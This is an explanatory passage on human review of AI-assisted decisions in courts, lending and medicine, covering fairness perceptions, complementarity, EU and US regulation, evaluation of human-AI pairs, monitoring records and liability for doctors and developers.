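One compromise is to automate only the decisions that favor the person affected. A court could let software approve releases but require a hearing before anyone is detained, and a lender could have an officer review every rejection. This gives a human decision to the people with the most reason to want one. It doesn't protect the public from a wrong release or a borrower from a loan they can't afford, so the AI's approvals still need to be accurate.

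### Review that changes nothing

If people are owed a human decision, the human has to actually consider the case. The public may not insist on this. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say.

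Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Adding human review eliminated this gap, even when the reviewer hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, so a court that looked only at the average response could miss continuing distrust in that group.

Chen and colleagues warn that this risks "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 300 defendants, 100 of them needlessly. One judge studies the files and releases 60 of those 100, while another approves each recommendation within a minute and releases none. If the public considers both procedures as fair as an ordinary hearing, a court under pressure to save money has little reason to pay for the careful review.

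The second court has automated its decisions without having to defend automation. Because the algorithm officially doesn't decide alone, nobody has asked whether it is good enough to do so. The court's decisions will be exactly as accurate as the algorithm's, and defendants won't have had a real hearing.

The experiments measured how fair the decisions seemed to study participants, and defendants might care much more about how closely the judge looked at their case. But the finding is a good reason not to use public approval as evidence that human review works. A court needs to know how often reviewers change a recommendation and, where possible, whether those changes were right. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that a review is superficial, since the recommendations may be good.

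### Complementarity as evidence instead of a goal

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that researchers have used complementarity for the wrong purpose, and they give four reasons why it is a poor gold standard.

The first complaint about complementarity is that it lacks a clear theory. Existing models describe how people and AI differ in information and abilities, but not how a person should reconcile conflicting judgements. Researchers can also calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to follow the AI today, or to tell whether last year's result still holds after a software update.

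The most important criticism here is that complementarity is relative to how well the person and the AI each perform alone. If a person is right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the pair 40%, the pair achieves complementarity but is still wrong 60% of the time. If the AI is perfect, complementarity is impossible, even though a person who always defers to it would never be wrong. A good average can also hide worse results for a particular group. Reporting only whether a pair achieves complementarity leaves out how large the gain is and how much work it took.

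Ferrario and colleagues propose an alternative based on computational reliabilism. On this view, someone is justified in accepting a computational process's output if the process is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate results for the task. They treat the person, the AI and the rules for how they interact as one process. A patient who can't check a diagnosis may be justified in accepting it because the process behind it is reliable.

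Past complementarity is evidence of reliability because it suggests that the person or the AI alone would have done worse. But it is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Other evidence includes whether the AI predicts the right thing, whether users are competent, and whether anyone monitors the results. The paper gives the example of a forensic examiner who uses speaker-recognition software. The examiner and the software are both accurate and usually agree, so further discussion would improve the results only slightly while delaying investigations and court hearings. The laboratory can be reliable without trying to maximise complementarity.

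To make such claims testable, the paper includes a reporting checklist with 14 items, which this table condenses:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Scope | Intended uses, excluded cases, and when the system should abstain or pass a case on |
| Procedure | How the person uses the AI's output, and what happens when they disagree |
| Users | Who may use the system, their training, and checks on their competence |
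| Performance | Results for the person, the AI and the pair, including results for subgroups |
| Complementarity | Whether it occurs, how large the gain is, and whether it lasts |
| Cost | Time, staff or money that the interaction requires, and whether the gain justifies it |
| Validity | Why the target, data and definition of fairness suit the decision |
| Uncertainty | When an uncertain prediction leads to human review |
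| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring, incident reports, fairness audits, and who is responsible |

For the cost item, Ferrario and colleagues define a net gain:

net gain = min( L(person), L(AI) ) − L(pair) − λ × c

Here c is the time or other resources the interaction takes, and λ is the smallest improvement an institution would accept per unit of c. Suppose a doctor makes errors in 20% of cases, an AI in 15% and the pair in 12%, and working together takes five extra minutes per case. The pair's error rate is 3 percentage points lower than the AI's. A hospital that wants at least half a point per minute requires 2.5 points, so its net gain is 0.5 points. A busier hospital that wants a full point per minute requires 5 points, so pairing the doctor with the AI isn't worthwhile there.

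### Would a checklist be enough?

People who want a measurable target will probably object that an institution can fill in a checklist without improving any decisions. The 14 items have no weights or pass mark, and Ferrario and colleagues say that the importance of each depends on the context. A vendor whose product makes doctors less accurate could point to its excellent training and documentation. It would be much harder for the vendor to evade the question of whether doctors and the AI together make fewer errors than the AI alone.

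They could add that most of the criticisms call for a better measure. Researchers can report the size of the gain, set a minimum score, and publish results for each subgroup. The net-gain formula already subtracts the cost. Having to know the right answers is a problem for every measure of accuracy, including the performance results on the checklist.

Ferrario and colleagues have a good reason for advising regulators not to make complementarity compulsory. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 74% of patients correctly. With one AI, they reach 88%, which is less than the 90% that AI scores alone. With another, they reach 82%, which is more than the 75% that AI scores alone. If complementarity were required, regulators would reject the first AI and approve the second, even though doctors using the second would make 6 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients.

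A target based on joint decision quality avoids this, because it favors the pair that scores 88%. Regulators could still require a comparison with the AI alone and ask an institution to justify any shortfall beyond a stated margin. A court might reasonably accept the 2-point shortfall in this example to give a defendant a real hearing. The benefit to a patient is harder to see when a radiologist she never meets has the final say.

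## Who evaluates the human-AI pair, and who answers for it?

Regulators can't enforce a standard for the decisions that people and AI make together unless someone measures the quality of those decisions, and few current rules require such measurement. Most require a test of the software and, separately, a competent person to use or supervise it. The table lists the legal minimum under each set of rules, which a court, bank or hospital can exceed.

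| Rules | Model, person or pair? | Who tests, and when | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, courts and credit | Model | Developer, before sale (from December 2027) | The institution using it, and authorities on request |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Model | Developer, with an outside assessor, before sale (from August 2028) | The assessor, the institution and authorities |
| EU rule on solely automated decisions | None | n/a | n/a |
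| FDA, software that counts as a device | Model, or the pair for some imaging software | Developer, before sale | FDA, with a public summary |
| FDA, exempt decision support | None | n/a | n/a |
| US bank guidance | Model | Bank, before and during use | The bank and its examiners |
| US court risk tools | Model, if anything | Developer or state, at varying times | Varies. In Wisconsin, judges get written warnings |

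### Europe's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including AI that helps courts apply the law, AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the administration of justice, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, puts credit assessment under the earlier date and medical devices under the later one.

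If a system is already on the market when the duties start, the duties apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged diagnostic system from 2027 indefinitely, and buy more copies of it.

A developer can't avoid the EU's AI Act just by leaving the decision to a person. In one example from the European Commission, a system counts as high-risk even though it only recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefits. Under American medical law, by contrast, software can be exempt from regulation if it gives advice that a doctor can check.

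For courts, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists systems that draft a judge's reasoning or suggest how precedents apply to the facts. Software that only polishes a judge's prose is exempt. An assistant like Pakistan's JudgeGPT could be listed or exempt, depending on what its makers intend it for.

None of the European Commission's court examples is a pretrial risk score. A fixed points formula like the Public Safety Assessment might not count as AI under the Act, which defines AI as a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that some automated decision systems fall outside that definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on what developers and users of high-risk systems must do.

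The Act divides oversight between the developer and the institution that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the institution to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The institution must also monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people when high-risk AI has helped to make a decision about them. A bank fulfils the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. Public authorities and users of credit scoring must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

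None of these duties requires evidence that the overseers improve decisions. A developer could provide a clear override button and a hospital could train its doctors well, and the doctors might still use the button mostly to reject correct advice.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find further problems with how the Act handles automation bias, the only psychological bias it names. The developer must enable people to be aware of the bias, but awareness may not reduce it. The institution, not the developer, controls some of its causes, such as workload and time pressure. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's demand for "effective" oversight should oblige both developers and institutions to take measures that make over-reliance less likely.

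Enforcing even the weaker duty would be hard. A doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation may have been biased or may have had good reason to agree, so proving bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the instructions users got and check time stamps for signs of inattention. Judicial decisions often can't be checked against an independent answer, because the only test of a ruling is another legal procedure.

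They also warn that the Act could push developers too far the other way. A developer worried about automation bias might encourage users to override the AI more often, and the extra mistakes would harm the people affected by the decisions. This is a real danger in medicine, since doctors overrode the AI wrongly more often than rightly in four of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

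The 2026 amendment further reduced the duties on people. Institutions must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission can also relax specific duties for medical devices, including the developer's duty on human oversight, where medical device law already gives equal protection.

### When a score is already a decision

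A separate European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

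In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether advice can count as an automated decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

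Under the judgment, what people do with the advice matters more than the formal division of roles, so a lender's override records could become legal evidence. If officers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score is arguably the decision. The Zhejiang lender would have a good defense under this rule, because its officers approved many applicants whom its model would have rejected.

But that defense would hold equally well if the officers' changes had lost money, because Article 22 protects people from having no human decision-maker, and a human who decides badly satisfies it. The rule could even encourage a lender to make overrides for show.

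### American medical software

In the United States, the FDA's role depends on whether software is legally a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some software, but never software that analyses medical images, so a developer needs FDA review for an X-ray classifier. A program that reads a patient's notes and recommends treatment may be exempt if the doctor can check its reasons. If it is exempt, the developer doesn't have to show the FDA how accurate it is or how doctors use it.

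The exemption relies on doctors noticing bad advice when they can see the reasons for it. The evidence for this is mixed. Explanations made Chinese loan officers' overrides more accurate, but in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, they did not clearly protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model's predictions.

Most AI medical devices reach the American market after the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The evidence FDA expects depends on what the software does. Software that moves urgent scans up the queue usually needs only a test of its standalone accuracy and speed. For software that helps radiologists make diagnoses, FDA's classification rules require evidence that it improves their performance. The developer typically has a group of radiologists read old images with and without the software.

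That tests the pair, and it is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring such a test. But it tests only for augmentation, so a product can pass even if the software alone would have done better than the pair. The readers also know they are in a study and may have more time than they do at work. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows why such tests are worth requiring, since an AI that beat most of the radiologists didn't improve their average accuracy.

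The FDA has endorsed a broader version of this idea. In 2021, it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing ten nonbinding principles to guide developers of medical devices that use machine learning. One principle is to focus on the performance of the human-AI team rather than the model in isolation.

### American banks and courts

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes the new guidance as covering how banks develop, validate and monitor models. Validation includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. That definition excludes the loan officer who uses the model, even if the officer changes half of its recommendations.

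The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, and the regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of both. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and banks won't face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

The 2011 guidance asked banks to track how overrides performed, and treated frequent or successful ones as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. That helps improve the model, but it overlooks the possibility that a good officer knows things no model could include. Banks that kept these records already have much of what they need to evaluate the officer and model as a pair.

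Courts have even less guidance. The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had mentioned a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy.

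The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it. It also required written warnings with each COMPAS score. These had to tell judges that:

- the formula was a trade secret
- the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population
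- some studies suggested that it overstated the risk of minority offenders.

In *Loomis*, the court made the judge responsible for using the score properly without asking whether judges can. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk of Black defendants still doesn't know how much to adjust a particular score, or whether other evidence in the file already corrects for it. The court didn't ask for a comparison of sentences with and without the tool. Dane County, in the same state, later ran that kind of comparison on a different tool, used for bail, but *Loomis* didn't require it to.

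### Does requiring oversight assume too much?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks laws like these are based on a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, and Green argues that the research shows people mostly can't.

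He adds that the requirement can do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor. This danger resembles the "human-washing" that Chen and colleagues describe in courts.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. A county that wanted a bail algorithm, for example, would need evidence that judges' overrides correct more errors than they introduce, rather than just a promise that judges would have the final say.

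People do sometimes correct algorithms. About a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed their algorithm, and loan officers at the Chinese microlender did better with AI than either the officers or the AI did alone. But these successes don't justify assuming that oversight works in general, since nobody could have known which judges outperformed the algorithm without measuring their results.

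A more serious, practical objection is that the best evidence on oversight comes from real decisions, and an agency can't collect any if it has to prove its case before it starts. Green's proposal would need an exception for randomised pilots, with limits on how long they last and how many people they affect. Even then, a small county would hear too few cases to prove anything by itself.

Delaying a tool to review it can also harm people, because unaided judges and doctors make mistakes too. They never had to prove that they perform well compared with an algorithm. If a tool would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions a year, a two-year review would allow 2,000 that the tool would have prevented. This argument is strong when early evidence already favors the tool, as it did for AI in breast screening, but weak when nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms.

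Finally, oversight has purposes besides correcting individual errors. Someone has to notice when a system breaks down and switch it off, and a defendant may be owed a hearing however accurate the software is. An agency can meet Green's demand for evidence on the first purpose by planting faults and checking whether staff notice. The demand doesn't suit the second, because a right to be heard doesn't depend on whether hearings reduce errors. But an agency that defends oversight by appeal to that right should stop claiming that oversight makes the algorithm safe.

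In earlier work, Laux suggested a different remedy, which is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. Courts and legislatures already limit the damage a fallible official can do, for example by requiring reasons, limiting terms and having several people decide together. The same safeguards could apply to people who oversee AI and seem sensible, but each would need testing too. For example, several reviewers who see the same wrong recommendation may all make the same mistake.

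### Who could test the pair?

Four kinds of organisation could do the testing, and each lacks something important.

| Evaluator | Access to data | Incentive | Ability to run a large enough trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to the model, little to users' decisions and later outcomes | Wants results that help sales | Has money and many customers, but needs their cooperation |
| Court, bank or hospital | Has the decisions and often the outcomes, but not the model's inner workings | Wants good decisions, but may also want to defend its purchase | Usually has too few cases |
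| Regulator | Can demand documents, but rarely collects decisions itself | Wants to protect the public, and gets more blame for visible harm than for delay | Can require a trial, but seldom has the staff to run one |
| Independent body, such as a university | Depends on what the others share | Has the least at stake, unless a funder does | Can combine many sites, given money and permission |

Developers have the most obvious weakness as evaluators because they can choose the comparison that makes their product look best. For example, a company can report that doctors improved with its AI without reporting how the AI did alone. Developers' studies can still be useful, and the FDA regularly relies on them. But this risk is a reason to require developers to publish a plan that includes an AI-alone comparison before the study starts.

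A hospital is better placed to learn what its own doctors do, but it has too few cases to detect a small improvement quickly. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 18% requires about 12,000 cases in total, which would take four years to collect at a hospital with 3,000 suitable cases a year. Ten such hospitals together could collect that many in about five months, though in practice they would need somewhat more cases because doctors at the same hospital tend to behave alike.

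The strongest studies so far have mostly combined two of these roles. University researchers designed the Dane County and Utah trials, and the courts provided the cases. Lund University ran the MASAI trial within Sweden's public screening programme. A regulator could make this standard practice by requiring a shared trial before wide use, with developers paying into a common fund so that none chooses its own evaluator. For a low-stakes tool, the cost of a trial would probably outweigh the benefit, and basic monitoring would be enough.

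### Why results from one place may not carry over

Even a large, independent trial only provides evidence about the places where it was run. The Public Safety Assessment was harsher than the judge in Dane County but more lenient than the judges in Utah, so a third state couldn't tell from either trial how the tool would affect its own judges' decisions.

Differences in how common a problem is can have the same effect. Suppose an AI detects 90% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. At a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, half of the AI's flags are right. At a general practice where 1% have it, only about 8% of the same AI's flags are right. Doctors who learned at the clinic to take every flag seriously would order many unnecessary tests at the practice.

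The people also differ in how good they are alone and in how they use advice. Hospitals may differ in whether they show the AI's answer before or after the doctor looks at the case. Staff who know about a trial may take more care than they will once the system is routine. In the emergency department that tested SHAKED, doctors' use of the system fell by more than half within four weeks.

Instead of repeating the whole trial, a new site could collect a few hundred cases to find out how often its staff are right without the AI, how often the AI is right and how often the two disagree. The trial's result is more likely to hold there if these figures resemble those at the trial sites. Otherwise, the site needs its own test.

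### What to record after deployment

Monitoring can then show whether the pair still works. For each case, an institution would record:

- the person's first judgement, if the procedure asks for one before the advice appears
- the AI's recommendation and confidence, and the version of the software
- whether and when the person opened the recommendation
- the final decision, with a reason for any override
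- the outcome, once someone knows it.

With these records, a hospital can see changes that a test of the model alone would miss. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and doctors override it 10 times and are right 6 times. The pair gets 80 − 4 + 6 = 82 right. An update then raises the AI to 85, partly by fixing mistakes that the doctors used to catch. They still override it 10 times but are now right only 4 times, so the pair gets 85 − 6 + 4 = 83 right. The developer would report 5 more correct answers per 100 cases, although patients got only 1 more. The doctors' overrides used to add 2 correct answers and now remove 2, and the doctors would not have been told.

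Records alone can't show what would have happened without the advice, so the institution would still need to withhold it in a small random share of cases, where that is safe. This would also show whether staff were getting worse at making decisions without advice.

The EU's logging rule provides only part of this. Institutions must keep a system's automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The logs may show what the AI recommended but not what the person first thought or what happened to the patient. Six months is also too short to capture many outcomes. Researchers followed the Dane County defendants for two years, and the average loan at the Zhejiang lender ran for more than six months.

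The Commission must publish guidance for developers on monitoring their systems after sale, including a template for a monitoring plan, by September 2, 2027. The 2026 amendment made the template voluntary, but the template could still include the accuracy of overrides. That would be an easy way to get many developers to collect the same figures.

### How liability changes the pair

Doctors also have to consider what a jury might think of them overriding AI advice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a study that tested this with mock jurors. Michael Bernstein led the study, which had more than 1,300 participants and appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

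Participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the abnormality, although the radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same.

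Jurors have some reason to treat these cases differently, because a radiologist who has seen a flag has been warned and perhaps should have looked again. But at trial, jurors see only the overrides that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist thinks are clear, and 5 of the patients are ill. If the radiologist overrides every flag, 95 patients avoid an unnecessary test and 5 have a missed disease. If a missed disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test, overriding the flags does as much harm as 50 unnecessary tests, while following them would lead to 95. Overriding is the better choice, but only the 5 patients whose disease was missed might sue.

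Bernstein worries that radiologists will respond with "defensive medicine", ordering tests to protect themselves. They would then override fewer of the AI's positive findings, whether or not those findings were correct. The pressure to protect themselves might improve doctors' decisions where they reject too much good advice, as in several of the clinical studies. But it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad, and it is strongest when the AI raises an alarm, including a false one.

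Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, and Xi and Shroff (2025) summarise the finding in the same way in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The useful figure is the share of the AI's flags that are false, which varies with how common the disease is. A hospital that monitors its own system would have a local figure to give to a court.

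The order of work also affects how mock jurors judge the radiologist. In a follow-up study, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly found none. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

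Reading twice therefore offers doctors some legal protection for an honest disagreement. It also gives evaluators the record they need of the doctor's first judgement. However, it takes longer, and a second reading that changes nothing protects the doctor without helping the patient.

An earlier study by Kevin Tobia and colleagues in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* had similar results (Medical Xpress, *Potential jurors favor use of artificial intelligence in precision medicine*, 2021). American adults judged a doctor's response to AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that they viewed doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended something unusual, they didn't judge doctors more favorably for rejecting it.

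All these results come from people reading short, invented cases. A real jury hears expert witnesses and reaches a verdict together, and there are few precedents so far. The studies are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. Still, doctors may change their behavior because of what they expect a jury to do, long before anyone knows whether those expectations are right.

It is unsettled who else should pay. Johns Hopkins researchers, cited by Bettelheim, found that people consistently hold doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes doctors as in a "no-win" position because they are expected to rely on tools they can't see into and to take full responsibility for the result. Bettelheim and Owens's *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the American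 Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

Disclosure would help doctors, juries and evaluators. Shielding doctors completely from liability is harder to defend, because a doctor who can't be liable for following bad advice has less reason to check it. A narrower rule could protect doctors who follow a documented procedure, such as reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice and recording why they disagree with it.

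American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so their risk is political, and Albright's findings in Kentucky suggest that a recommendation can reduce that risk. A lender loses its own money on a bad loan but sees no loss when it turns away a good applicant. Judges and lenders are both more exposed to one kind of error than to the other, whatever the AI advises.

Moving liability to the developer would also distort incentives. New EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A developer that has to pay for harmful advice has good reason to improve it, but it can also protect itself by flagging everything or withholding advice in difficult cases. It would rarely have to pay when a doctor ignored correct advice. A hospital liable for the final diagnosis would have to pay whether the doctor followed harmful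 advice or ignored correct advice. It also controls the doctors' training, their workload and the records that would show what went wrong. The hospital is therefore the best candidate for most of the liability, though it would need a right to recover money from a developer that had hidden a fault.
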